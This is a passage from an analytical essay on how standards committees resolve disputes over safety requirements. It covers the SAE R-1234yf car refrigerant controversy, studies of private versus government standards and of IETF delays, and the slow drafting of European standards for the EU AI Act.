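| OOXML, 2007 | 26% of all votes, 47% of P-members' | Corrections to the text, then approval within seven months |

Whether the majority could offer enough to divide its opponents explains these results better than the size of the minority does. OOXML's opponents had nearly half of the P-members' votes in 2007 but gained the least. The opponents of ISO 45001 had many separate complaints, and each change to the text won over some of them, until only four countries still voted no. The opponents in SC 27 kept asking for one thing, the evidence behind the design, and since the NSA would not provide it, the editors had nothing left to offer them.

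The minority also needs to keep its votes throughout the process. OOXML's opponents lost enough votes in 30 days to fall below both thresholds, and an appeal could not restore those votes.

In each of these ballots, a no vote left things as they were. For the ciphers, that was the cautious result, because device makers could keep using ciphers with a fuller public record. For table saws at UL, it meant that manufacturers could keep selling saws that do not stop when they touch a finger. A high voting threshold makes it harder to approve something risky, but also harder to add a safeguard. ISO 45001 had elements of both, since its opponents feared that a weak standard would undermine existing law, while its supporters argued that workers in many countries would be safer with it.

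## A flammable car refrigerant at SAE

National bodies that disliked a draft at ISO or JTC 1 stayed on the committee and voted against it, but in early 2013 Daimler, Audi and BMW left an SAE research group that was studying a new refrigerant for car air conditioning. Daimler believed the refrigerant could catch fire after a crash. After the three companies left, the remaining members all agreed that it was safe.

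### Why carmakers needed a new refrigerant

For about two decades most car air conditioners used R-134a, a refrigerant that does not burn in normal use but warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. A 2006 EU directive limited car refrigerants to 150 times, starting with new types of car in 2011 and extending to all new cars in 2017.

Carmakers had two main candidates. Carbon dioxide can't burn, but it needs a completely new system, cools less well in hot climates and can make people drowsy or unconscious if enough leaks into the cabin, according to SAE International's *Industry Evaluation of low global warming potential refrigerant HFO1234yf* (2008). R-1234yf, a fluorine compound from Honeywell and DuPont, works in nearly the same equipment as R-134a and has only four times the warming effect of carbon dioxide.

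R-1234yf is mildly flammable. At room temperature it burns only if it makes up at least 6.2% of the air, and its flame spreads at 1.5 centimetres per second, compared with about 42 for petrol. When it burns or touches very hot metal, it forms hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas that attacks the skin, eyes and lungs. SAE's researchers used an exposure limit for hydrogen fluoride of 95 parts per million (ppm) over ten minutes, above which people may suffer lasting harm or find it harder to escape.

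### The research programme and the standards

SAE runs cooperative research programmes in which companies pay for shared studies. The one on R-1234yf began in 2007, with sponsors including Ford, General Motors, Toyota, Renault and Fiat. By December 2008 it had concluded that the refrigerant was safe in cars designed for it.

The programme produced evidence, while a separate SAE committee on interior climate control wrote the standards. Members of the programme helped the committee develop nine new or revised standards on subjects such as system safety, refrigerant purity and technician certification. The committee's vote counts do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether any German engineers opposed the standards as well as the research.

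The main safety standard, J639, requires a warning label, a switch that stops the compressor at high pressure, and a pressure relief device designed to keep refrigerant off hot surfaces. These measures guard against excess pressure, but the relief device does little if a crash cuts the refrigerant line.

EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2011), the rule that approved R-1234yf for new cars, gave J639 legal force in the United States. EPA had first proposed its own limits, including a requirement that the refrigerant never reach a flammable concentration in the engine compartment. Commenters objected that every leak exceeds that limit near the hole. EPA dropped three such limits and required manufacturers to follow J639 and keep an analysis of how their systems might fail.

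EPA relied on the SAE programme's 2009 estimate, which implied that the refrigerant would ignite about once a century across the entire American fleet. Test results from Germany's environment agency arrived late, and after a preliminary review EPA called many of the test conditions unrealistic. The SAE programme had no power to set rules, but its findings led EPA to replace the agency's own limits with SAE's standards.

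### Daimler's test

In August 2012 Daimler's engineers simulated a head-on collision by driving a Mercedes B-Class until it was hot and then opening a small hole in the refrigerant line. A mist of refrigerant and compressor oil sprayed over the turbocharged engine and caught fire immediately. Hydrogen fluoride turned the windscreen milky white. CHEManager's *Coolant Safety Row Puts the Heat on Europe's Carmakers* (2012) reports that the mixture ignited in more than two-thirds of these tests. ACR News' *Daimler shuns new refrigerant R1234yf* reports that R-134a did not ignite in similar tests.

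Daimler had simulated the leak without crashing the car. A real collision crushes the engine compartment, which leaves less room for refrigerant to mix with air. It also often releases engine coolant, whose steam can prevent ignition. SAE's researchers called Daimler's conditions "extremely idealized" in a statement in ACtion Magazine (2013).

Honeywell accused Daimler of designing the test to produce a fire so that it could avoid a refrigerant that cost ten times as much as R-134a. Daimler denied this and said that abandoning R-1234yf would raise its costs. Honeywell had more than 100 patents on R-1234yf, which could bring in about $70 per car, and the European Commission was already investigating whether the company had abused its dominant position. Both companies had money at stake, so their motives don't show whether the test was realistic.

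### A new estimate of the risk

SAE International (2012) responded by organising a new research group. Its 13 members included Daimler, Audi and BMW, as The Auto Channel (2012) reported that December.

The group used fault tree analysis, which breaks an accident down into the conditions that must all hold for it to happen. Here, a car has to crash and its air conditioning has to leak. The refrigerant then has to reach a hot enough surface at a flammable concentration, ignite and set the car on fire. For an occupant to be exposed to the fire, they must also be unable to get out. Analysts estimate the probability of each step, given the steps before it, and multiply these probabilities.

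The method can understate a risk if analysts treat related conditions as independent. If five conditions each hold in one case in ten and are independent, all five coincide in one case in 100,000. If two of them always occur together, all five coincide in one case in 10,000. Fast motorway driving, for example, makes both a very hot engine and a severe crash more likely. In *Clarifications to Questions Raised at 2nd Stakeholders Meeting on Fault Tree Analysis*, the SAE group's risk assessor, Lewandowski (2014), acknowledged that multiplying many factors can make a risk look too small. He said the group had reconsidered its inputs whenever a result seemed implausible, and that 84% of them came from statistics, tests, models, theory or vehicle design instead of expert judgement.

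The table gives the group's estimates and what they would mean for the American fleet, which EPA assumed to be 250 million cars, each driven 500 hours a year.

| Event | Per trillion hours of driving | In a fleet of American size |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is exposed to a vehicle fire caused by R-1234yf | 3 | About one every 3 years |
| Someone is injured or killed in a vehicle fire from any cause | 30,000 | About 3,750 a year |
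| R-1234yf causes a vehicle fire | 500 | About 60 a year |
| A vehicle catches fire from any cause | 1,000,000 | About 125,000 a year |

Lewandowski warned that converting the estimates into yearly numbers would exaggerate them, because the group had chosen cautious inputs. But the conversion shows why it matters which event the group counts. Fleet Maintenance's *SAE International Cooperative Research Project publishes a final report on R-1234yf* reports SAE's announcement that the risk was nearly six orders of magnitude below that of vehicle fires from all causes. That compares people exposed to refrigerant fires with all vehicle fires, whether or not anyone was trapped. If both sides of the comparison count fires, the refrigerant's share is one in 2,000, which is still small but more than 100 times larger than SAE's comparison suggested.

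Daimler's objections improved the analysis. Its input led to two new accident scenarios, according to ACHR News' *SAE's final R-1234yf safety research says risk is minimal* (2013), and the group estimated the frequency of fires at the request of German carmakers. The estimated risk of exposure to a fire was more than 30 times the 2009 figure for ignition, but the two analyses defined the event differently.

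### Three members leave

Daimler left the group in January 2013, and Audi also resigned, according to Gardner Web's *BMW quits industry group over refrigerant testing*. BMW gave up its observer role on 6 February. It told reporters that it doubted the methods could produce a definitive conclusion, though it was not calling the results wrong (Claims Journal, 2013). All ten remaining carmakers endorsed the final report that summer. Their unanimity is weak evidence of consensus because nearly a quarter of the original members had left.

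Daimler continued to argue its case in a working group that the European Commission set up later that year. Maratou (2013) reports in *MAC update* that Daimler claimed the SAE analysis "unduly dilutes the risks". Daimler said that coolant steam, crushed metal and heat shields did not reliably prevent fires.

The two sides also disagreed about how hot a surface must be to ignite the refrigerant. The SAE group used 700 °C, which Lewandowski described as the lower limit of all vehicle tests to date, but Daimler reported ignition at 635 °C. The German materials scientist Holtappels (2014) listed published values as low as 405 °C and explained that the result depends on airflow and on the size, roughness and material of the surface. A single threshold therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty, and engines spend more time above 635 °C than above 700 °C. If Daimler had stayed, it could have pressed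 the group to test a lower threshold before publishing.

### The German authority's tests

Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, bought four popular models that used R-1234yf: a Subaru Impreza, an Opel Mokka, a Hyundai i30 and a Mercedes B180. It crashed each at 40 km/h, a speed chosen to damage the air conditioning but leave room for refrigerant to mix with air. Technicians then repaired the cars enough to heat their engines to about the temperatures reached at top speed on a motorway. They released refrigerant and coolant through the damaged parts.

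*JRC technical and scientific support to the research on safety aspects* (2014), a review by scientists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the results.

| Level | Source of the leak | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parts that leaked after the crash | 4 | No fire, almost no hydrogen fluoride |
| 2 | Also parts that were damaged but had not leaked | 6 | No fire, almost no hydrogen fluoride |
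| 3 | Added or redirected leaks, often with hotter engines | 11 | Two fires, with 3,300 and 5,400 ppm of hydrogen fluoride |
| 3, with R-134a | The same leak as in the two fires | 1 | No fire, about 3 ppm |

Both fires occurred in the same car, in two of three identical tests. The KBA measured the gas under the bonnet and found none in the cabin, but it could measure there for only about 30 seconds.

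KBA's *Report on flammability and HF exposure trials with vehicle air conditioning systems* (2013) concluded that there was not enough evidence of a serious risk to justify immediate action. It also said that R-1234yf tended to make cars less safe than R-134a did and strongly recommended more research, so each side could quote it accurately.

### What counts as an acceptable risk

The disagreement was partly about whether to compare R-1234yf with R-134a. The KBA did so and found the new refrigerant worse. The Joint Research Centre declined, because under EU product safety law a product isn't dangerous just because a safer one exists. The law requires a product to be acceptably safe in "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use". The centre accepted the first two levels of testing as a guide to whether R-1234yf met that standard, but considered the combination of conditions at level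 3 too unlikely.

It had some evidence for that view. Cars in Europe cover only about 0.01% of their distance at more than 180 km/h, a speed that can make an engine very hot, though towing a caravan uphill can do the same. German accident researchers found that 27 of 4,400 cars had the kind of body damage assumed in the two fires, but they had not checked whether the refrigerant lines broke. Nobody calculated the probability of all the conditions occurring together. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, complained in *European JRC report on R1234yf* that the Commission had not asked for a comprehensive assessment of the refrigerant.

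Lewandowski argued that a demand for no increase in risk was unworkable, since any replacement that met the climate limit would be either more flammable or more toxic. This is a good argument against keeping R-134a permanently, but a weaker one against Daimler, which wanted to replace it with carbon dioxide. The choice between a more flammable refrigerant and a more toxic one depends on how well engineers can control each risk.

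The SAE estimate was also an average across the world's cars. Daimler was responsible for its own models, some with hot turbocharged engines, in Germany, where parts of the motorway network have no speed limit. Even if SAE's estimate was right, the risk in a particular Mercedes could be much higher than the average. On the evidence available in 2014, SAE's group had the stronger case that few people would be hurt. Daimler had shown that a fire was possible, which earlier tests had largely missed, but not that it was likely.

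Neither side's crash tests covered every way a car can burn. DUH (2014), a German environmental group, called for tests of fires in tunnels and car parks, where burning cars could release hydrogen fluoride even if the refrigerant had not started the fire. SAE's consultants at Gradient (2013) had argued that carbon monoxide and other fumes would matter more than hydrogen fluoride in a vehicle fire.

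### Daimler goes back to R-134a

Daimler's legal obligation came from the EU directive, not SAE's standards, and R-1234yf was the only compliant refrigerant ready for production. Daimler had obtained approval for three new types of car on the basis that they would use R-1234yf, but filled them with R-134a instead. It sold 133,713 of these cars between January and June 2013, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Germany* (2018).

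France blocked the certification of several Mercedes models, Just Auto reported. Germany backed Daimler, and the KBA let it build more cars under a 2008 approval, to which the new limit did not yet apply. The Commission took Germany to court over both practices.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in October 2018 that Germany had broken EU law by failing to bring the 133,713 cars into conformity and to penalise Daimler. The court said a national authority may delay enforcement while it investigates "cogent and reliable objective evidence" of a serious risk, but must enforce the rules promptly if it cannot establish that risk. The KBA had its results in October 2013 but did not order Daimler to convert the cars until March 2017, and Daimler challenged that order. The court rejected the Commission's complaint about the older approval because the directive allowed such extensions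 until 2017.

By then Daimler had changed its position on R-1234yf. In November 2015 it told the KBA that it had found safety measures for using the refrigerant in new cars. It also developed carbon dioxide systems, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Mobile air-conditioning*.

In the United States, EPA (2022) extended its approval of R-1234yf to certain off-road vehicles and adopted newer editions of the SAE standards. The extension suggests that 11 years of use had not alarmed the regulator, but it does not confirm SAE's risk estimate. Even 60 fires a year caused by R-1234yf would be hard to notice among the country's more than 100,000 others unless investigators checked each one for the refrigerant's role.

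### What leaving gained and cost

Leaving allowed the German carmakers to avoid endorsing a conclusion they did not accept. If they had stayed, SAE might have cited their participation as support, even if they disagreed with parts of the report. BMW objected only to the method, so it could leave without claiming that the refrigerant was dangerous.

The German carmakers' departure did not stop the report or oblige anyone to answer their objections. ANSI requires written replies and recirculation for a standards ballot, but a research group has no equivalent. By leaving, the carmakers also gave up the influence that had already won them new scenarios and an estimate of fires. The Commission's working group gave Daimler a public hearing after SAE had published its conclusion.

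Daimler gained more from publishing its test than from leaving the programme. The test led SAE to reopen its analysis and the KBA to crash-test four cars, because Daimler had evidence that others could check. Daimler could also act alone because it had its own test track, a government willing to defend it and an older approval that let it keep selling cars with R-134a. A consumer group that left the same programme would have had none of these.

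## What studies of many committees find

Few committee members who lose a dispute have Daimler's resources, and disputes that reach the courts or the newspapers may be unusual in other ways too. Two researchers looked for more general patterns. One compared private standards with government standards for the same hazards, and the other measured how long 249 committees took to do their work.

### Private and government standards for the same hazards

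It is hard to judge whether a private standard is strict enough, because nobody knows what a regulator would have required instead. Cheit (1990), in *Setting Safety Standards*, avoided this problem by studying four hazards for which both a private organisation and a US federal agency had written a standard. The research included 72 interviews, with fieldwork in 1984 and 1985.

The data were too poor for a full comparison of costs and benefits, so Cheit called a standard reasonable if there was credible evidence that it had more than trivial benefits and that its costs did not greatly exceed them.

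| Hazard | Private standard | Government standard |
|---|---|---|
| Dust explosions in grain elevators | NFPA 61B: too lax | OSHA: reasonable |
| Fires on aircraft | NFPA 408: too strict | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA): too strict |
| Fires from wood stoves | UL 1482: reasonable | CPSC labelling rule: too strict |
| Carbon monoxide from gas heaters without a flue | American Gas Association standard: reasonable | CPSC: reasonable |

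None of the government standards was too lax, and in all four cases the agencies probably underestimated the costs and overestimated the benefits. The private standards varied much more, and NFPA's aircraft standard was stricter than the FAA's on portable fire extinguishers. The engineers on NFPA's committee chose the number and type of extinguishers by professional norms and never openly discussed the cost. They may have felt free to do so because the standard had few users.

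Cheit found that private committees tended to be strict on questions that engineers regarded as technical, as long as compliance did not cost manufacturers too much. The committees were reluctant to tell managers how to run a plant, to protect customers from their own mistakes or to require new technology.

The grain elevator standard shows the effect of this reluctance. A grain explosion usually starts small and shakes loose the dust on floors and beams, where even a layer one-hundredth of an inch thick is enough to feed larger explosions. NFPA's committee concentrated on sparks and other sources of ignition, although in two surveys investigators could not identify the source of more than half the explosions. Its members considered cleaning to be management's business, and most of the standard applied only to new elevators. OSHA required cleaning when dust reached a set level, in existing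 elevators as well as new ones, but took almost ten years to do so.

For gas heaters, the private committee and the government each supplied something the other lacked. Since the 1960s, European manufacturers had used a sensor that shuts off the heater when oxygen runs low, but the American committee left it optional. Cheit thought the most likely reason was fear of lawsuits. If a sensor failed, the victim could blame the manufacturer, but without a sensor, the manufacturer could blame the victim for not ventilating the room.

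The CPSC first planned to ban these heaters and then required the sensor by a fixed date. It took the technical requirement, a shut-off at 18% oxygen, from the committee's optional text. The sensor became standard equipment, and the CPSC later withdrew its own rule because the private standard now served the same purpose. Manufacturers could meet the committee's requirement, but the agency's deadline was needed to make them do so.

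Private standards were also more workable. UL and the gas association's laboratory gave manufacturers time to sell old stock and revised their standards regularly. UL also inspected factories at least four times a year. Agencies tended to act once, often after a disaster, and then leave the rule unchanged. For wood stoves, the CPSC added only a label to what UL already required, with no evidence that the label would have a measurable benefit.

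These results probably make private standards look better than they typically are. Cheit chose private organisations with good reputations and excluded trade associations, to find out how well private standards could work. Some of UL's strictness also came from a process it has since abandoned. In the 1980s its own engineers wrote the standards and could adopt them without a consensus among manufacturers. UL switched to voting panels in 2000, and its panel later rejected the table saw requirement that UL favoured. The old process might not have produced that requirement either, since UL's engineers were wary of any device that only one company sold.

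### Influence without a vote

A company can shape a standard by supplying the evidence for it. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a private organisation despite its name, recommends exposure limits for about 600 chemicals in workplaces. Cheit cites a study that found the organisation had relied largely or entirely on unpublished information from companies for 104 of these limits, about one in six. The companies may have had the best data, but outsiders could not check it.

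Alliances outside the committee matter too. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010) describes a study of wireless telecommunications by Leiponen (2008), which found that a company's place in a network of alliances was correlated with the success of its proposals. A rule that caps each interest category's share of the votes does not limit either kind of influence.

Cheit describes research by Michael Hunt on the trade association for home appliance manufacturers, whose staff obtained stricter standards than its member companies would have supported on their own.

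### How commercial interests slow a committee

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards the internet runs on, such as the rules for routing data. Its drafts and mailing lists are public, and Simcoe used them to follow 2,601 drafts that 249 working groups considered between 1993 and 2003, when the internet changed from an academic network into a commercial one.

A draft becomes a standard after the group's chair decides there is "rough consensus" and a steering group agrees. Simcoe estimated how much commercial conflict a group was likely to have from the share of organisations on its mailing list with a commercial internet address (.com or .net), and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

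Groups with many companies might be slow for other reasons, such as working on harder problems. Simcoe therefore compared the IETF's standards with documents it publishes to report an experiment or give advice without endorsing a technology as a standard. These documents go through the same steps, often in the same working groups, but companies have little reason to fight over them. If harder problems alone caused the delays, both kinds of document should take longer as more companies join.

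Only the standards slowed down, by 7.8 days relative to the comparison documents for each additional percentage point of company participation. Company participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of nearly eight months. The average standard took 774 days, or a little over two years.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Simcoe estimated an effect of 5.4 days per point when he compared documents from the same working group, and 12.3 days when he allowed for drafts switching from one track to the other. Over 30 points, those estimates come to about five months and a year. The measure also captures disagreement only indirectly, since a group made up entirely of companies might agree on everything. But the effect was largest for standards closest to the software people use, such as instant messaging, where companies had rival products to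 protect.

Proposals with an academic or non-profit author had an extra delay of about five months. This evidence is weaker, since the effect shrank to three months and was no longer statistically significant when proposals were compared within the same working group. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to offer in a compromise, because they could not license patents in return or trade support across several committees. A consumer group on a safety committee also has less to offer for these reasons.

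The delays were not necessarily harmful, since a longer argument may produce a better standard. Simcoe did not measure whether users would have preferred a quicker decision.

### Consensus as a contest of waiting

*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) offers an explanation for why companies that all want a standard can spend months failing to agree on one. It models the process as a waiting contest between two sides that ends when one concedes. Each side proposes a standard and knows the quality of its own proposal but not of the other's. Neither can pay the other to give in, and no compromise between the proposals is possible.

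The side with the better proposal gains more from winning, so it holds out longer. If the two sides are otherwise alike, the better proposal wins, but only after a delay. The length of the delay depends on vested interest, which is how much more a side gains if its own proposal is adopted than if an equally good rival is. With no vested interest, the sides agree at once. If vested interest doubles, so does the time each side will wait. When vested interest is very strong, both sides could do better by tossing a coin at the start.

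Farrell and Simcoe also consider a neutral voter who cannot tell which proposal is better. This voter can let the contest run for a while, so that the backers of weak proposals drop out, and then choose at random from the rest. Balance rules therefore serve a purpose beyond fairness, because members with no product at stake can break a deadlock. Limits on what a patent holder can charge also help by reducing the gain from winning.

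*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011), a later overview, describes other ways to avoid deadlock, including leaving disputed parts of a standard optional and sending rivals to separate committees. Both are riskier for safety, as the optional oxygen sensor and the rival standards for portable generators illustrate.

A simplified version of the model, in which neither side has secrets, shows where the delay comes from. Suppose winning is worth $10 million more than losing, and each year of delay costs each side $1 million. A side that holds out for another year then breaks even when the other side has about a one-in-ten chance of conceding that year. Neither side would concede now if the chance were higher, or wait if it were lower, so in the symmetric solution each side concedes at a rate of 0.1 a year. Because either side can end the contest, it ends at a rate of 0.2 a year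 and lasts 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 years on average.

| Extra value of winning | Yearly cost of delay to each side | Rate at which each side concedes | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 million | 0.1 a year | 5 years |
| $20 million | $1 million | 0.05 a year | 10 years |
| $10 million | $2 million | 0.2 a year | 2.5 years |

In the first case, each side has an even chance of gaining $10 million but expects to lose $5 million through delay, so its expected net gain is zero. About one such contest in seven lasts more than ten years.

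### When delay costs one side nothing

Farrell and Simcoe assume that both sides would rather have either standard than none, but in many safety disputes one side would prefer no standard. The following extension of the example is analysis, not a result from their paper.

Suppose the dispute is over a tip-over switch that would cost heater manufacturers $2 million a year. They avoid this expense while the committee argues, so they have no reason to concede. The supporters cannot outlast them, and if waiting costs the supporters $1 million a year, their best choice is to give in immediately. The expected delay falls from five years to zero, and the requirement is lost or weakened, however good it was. Quick agreement may therefore mean only that one side lost nothing by waiting.

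Supporters of a safety requirement do not always give in. The old standard stays in place whether they concede or hold out, and holding out may only require them to keep attending meetings. They may be willing to do that for years, as the supporters of safer table saws did at UL. The dispute can then go on indefinitely, mostly harming people who have no seat on the committee.

A regulator can change the opponents' calculation. Suppose the government might impose a rule that would cost the manufacturers $30 million more than the committee's version. If the chance of this is 5% a year, waiting saves them $2 million a year against an expected loss of $1.5 million, so the threat may achieve nothing. At 10%, the expected loss is $3 million. Waiting then costs them $1 million a year on balance, as in the symmetric example, which gives them a reason to settle. This fits the dispute over dressers,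 in which manufacturers resisted the CPSC's requests for years but accepted stronger tests when Congress was about to set a deadline.

### What the evidence leaves out

Few standards developers publish their ballots and the arguments behind them. Researchers have studied the IETF statistically partly because its archives are open, and a more secretive organisation might behave differently.

Well-known disputes are also a poor sample of how committees handle safety requirements. In the 1980s ANSI classed about 900 of its approved standards as concerning safety and health, according to Cheit, but outsiders can follow in detail mostly the disputes that led to a lawsuit, a federal rulemaking or the release of company files. Committees that adopt a sound requirement without a fight leave little record, which makes the process look worse than it is. There is also little record of requirements that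 nobody proposed because they would certainly lose, which makes the process look better than it is, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

The IETF's standards also differ from safety standards because they exist to make products work together, as do about 43% of American National Standards by Farrell and Simcoe's count. A company whose software cannot exchange messages with anyone else's has a strong reason to settle, but a manufacturer can sell heaters without a tip-over switch. Simcoe's eight-month figure therefore does not predict how long a safety committee will take. Opponents who lose nothing by waiting could hold out for much longer, and ASHRAE took 32 months to delete one note about smoking.

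## The European standards for the AI Act

Opponents of a safety requirement can often gain by waiting, because the old rules stay in place while a committee argues. Late standards for the EU's AI Act also gave legislators a reason to postpone part of the law itself. The first rules for high-risk AI will now apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing last updated in October 2026.

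The Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. High-risk systems include AI for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI used as a safety component in a regulated product. Their providers must manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight, among other duties. The Act states these duties in general terms, and harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. A provider that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, so most companies will probably read the standard more closely than the law.

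### What the Commission asked for

In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's recognised standards organisations, created a joint technical committee on AI called JTC 21. It is separate from JTC 1, the ISO and IEC committee with a similar name.

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, so the experts had to start from a legislative proposal. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one based on the adopted Act and moved the deadline to August, which they also missed. The new deadline was unrealistic because no draft had yet reached public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies vote and anyone can comment.

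The request covers risks to fundamental rights as well as safety. The European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, pointed out in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* that the committee would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. For example, engineers can't determine by measurement how much unequal treatment to accept from software that ranks job applicants.

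The request does not cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any standards for them. It refers their providers instead to a code of practice, but following the code does not give providers a presumption of conformity.

Much of what outsiders know about the drafts comes from a newsletter that JTC 21's group on inclusiveness issues with the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). The table combines ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) and its February 2026 newsletter with a July 2026 list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The letters "pr" mark a draft.

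| Subject | Standard | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent to the Commission around the end of 2025, still in development in July 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229 | Draft sent to the Commission in early 2026, later split into three parts |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Drafting group aimed for mid-June 2026 to finish its work before the enquiry |
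| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Same target as the draft on bias |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Full redraft in late 2025 after criticism from the Commission |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | New start in late 2025 |

### From draft to citation

A working group writes each draft and invites comments from the committee. The draft's editor proposes an answer to every comment. A member who disagrees with an answer can request reconsideration by a deadline, and the group then meets to discuss those requests.

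Circulating answers and giving members a deadline to object saves a great deal of meeting time, but it favours members who can check hundreds of answers quickly. For the first part of prEN 18229, the editor circulated the answers in December 2025 and members had until 4 January 2026 to object. An AI company can more easily pay someone to check the list over Christmas than a charity can.

The Commission then checks whether the draft could serve as a harmonised standard. In November 2025 it said it would do this for every requested standard before the public enquiry. Early checks can prevent a late rejection, but they mean the Commission influences a draft before the public sees it.

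In the enquiry, people and organisations can comment through their country's standards body even if they do not belong to it. The working group revises the draft in response. According to the annex to a 2026 reply from the European Commission, the national members ordinarily then hold a second ballot, the formal vote, before CEN and CENELEC ratify the standard.

At CEN and CENELEC, a draft passes only if enough national members vote for it and their countries have a large enough share of the population. Suppose each test requires more than half, and five countries vote, one with 80 million people and four with 10 million each. If only the four small countries vote yes, the draft fails because they have a third of the population, even though they are 80% of the members. If only the large country and one small country vote yes, the draft fails because they are 40% of the members, even though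 they have 75% of the population.

The first of those drafts would have passed under ISO's rules, because only one vote in five was negative. Under the European count, large countries have more power to block a standard but cannot adopt one by themselves. A company or campaign group with a limited budget therefore has more to gain from persuading Germany's national body than Malta's.

After a standard is published, the Commission assesses the text, including an annex that matches its clauses to the law. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal.

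### The risk-management draft

The draft most directly related to safety is prEN 18228. It describes how providers can identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout an AI system's life, and it explicitly addresses vulnerable people. It also gives methods for deciding whether a provider's safeguards achieve "an acceptable level of risk". A strict definition of "acceptable" could keep some products off the market, but under a loose one, a provider could conform by documenting a risk and accepting it.

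Some participants have stated their aims publicly. In June 2025 JTC 21 held internal ballots on two drafts, apparently those on risk and quality management. ETUC's experts met on 13 June to prepare joint comments, and CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* describes their aim as standards that reflect workers' needs and uphold strong safeguards. The consumer organisation ANEC held a public webinar on consumer vulnerability and the AI Act standards that December. The draft's attention to vulnerable people fits ANEC's interests, but this does not show that ANEC was responsible for it.

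In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed every draft standard for the Act. They found problems with the level of detail in the requirements, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. The Commission had also ruled out using ISO/IEC 42001, an international management-system standard, in place of the quality-management standard, partly because ISO/IEC 42001 uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act.

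It is much harder to find out what AI companies asked for, because the working documents are confidential. The tobacco companies' plans for ASHRAE became public only because courts forced the release of their files, and there has been no similar disclosure for the AI standards.

By November 2025 the working group had more than 400 reconsideration requests on prEN 18228 to review. At ten minutes each, they would take more than eight working days. So many requests suggest serious disagreement with the editor's answers, but they could have come from members who wanted a stricter standard, members who wanted a weaker one, or both.

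The group was also revising the scope to clarify which organisations the standard applies to. A narrower scope could weaken the standard, as the exemption for nightstands weakened the old dresser standard, but clarification can equally close such a gap. The revised scope was still awaiting approval in February 2026, and ETUC did not report which organisations the revision added or removed.

Members had also contributed material for a catalogue of AI risks. The group set the catalogue aside to finish the standard sooner and planned to take it up as a separate project in 2026. Luxembourg's July list includes a planned Technical Report titled "Check List for AI Risks Management", which is probably the same project under a new name. Because it would be a Technical Report, anyone following the standard would not have to use the checklist.

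There are good arguments for leaving the catalogue out. New risks appear quickly, and a binding list might encourage providers to look no further. But without a catalogue, a provider may miss risks that other developers already know about. Requiring providers to at least consider the listed risks would also give auditors a firmer basis for objecting. Whether the omission weakened the standard depends on whether the contributors had proposed such a requirement, and the public record does not show whether they had.

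The working group finished its text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* had reported that the draft was expected to reach public enquiry soon. But in July 2026 Luxembourg still listed it as under development. On 21 October, European Parliament Research also listed it as under development, along with every other standard for high-risk AI except EN 18286.

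### The October 2025 measures

By the autumn of 2025, CEN and CENELEC had missed both of the Commission's deadlines. Their technical boards met from 14 to 16 October and adopted a package of measures intended to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the package as exceptional and temporary.

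The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments". If the public enquiry on a draft was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and leave the enquiry comments for the next version of the standard.

The boards argued that the Act could not work well without standards and that they had to balance speed with inclusiveness and consensus. They stressed that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental groups, and that the public enquiry would remain open to everyone. The Commission supported them and attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise, which a small group of experienced people could help relieve.

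If members disagree about the content, however, a small group can only produce the text faster, and the disagreement will remain when the draft reaches the national bodies. Members left out of the group also lose much of their influence, because text is easier to change while it is being drafted than in a final round of comments.

Leaving comments for the next version is the riskier measure. Suppose a country supports the risk-management standard but notices during the enquiry that a clause would let providers skip testing on children. Under the ordinary procedure, it can vote yes, ask for a correction and check it before the formal vote. Under the October measures, if the enquiry vote passed, the standard would go straight to publication with the faulty clause unchanged. JTC 21 promised to start on the next version immediately, but companies could meanwhile rely on the first one if the Commission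 cited it.

This gives careful members a reason to vote no. Only a failed enquiry preserves both the chance of a correction and the second vote, so a rule intended to save a few months could make drafts more likely to fail. It is not publicly known whether any country reasoned this way in the first enquiry after the decision.

### The quality-management standard

That enquiry was on prEN 18286, which describes how AI providers should set up a quality management system, including procedures for documentation and for controlling an AI system throughout its life. Like ISO 45001, it governs how an organisation works. It does not set requirements for how accurate or fair the AI system has to be.

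The enquiry closed in January 2026, and the draft failed both counts of the vote. Too few national members voted in favour, and their countries had too small a share of the population. A few large countries could not have produced this result on their own.

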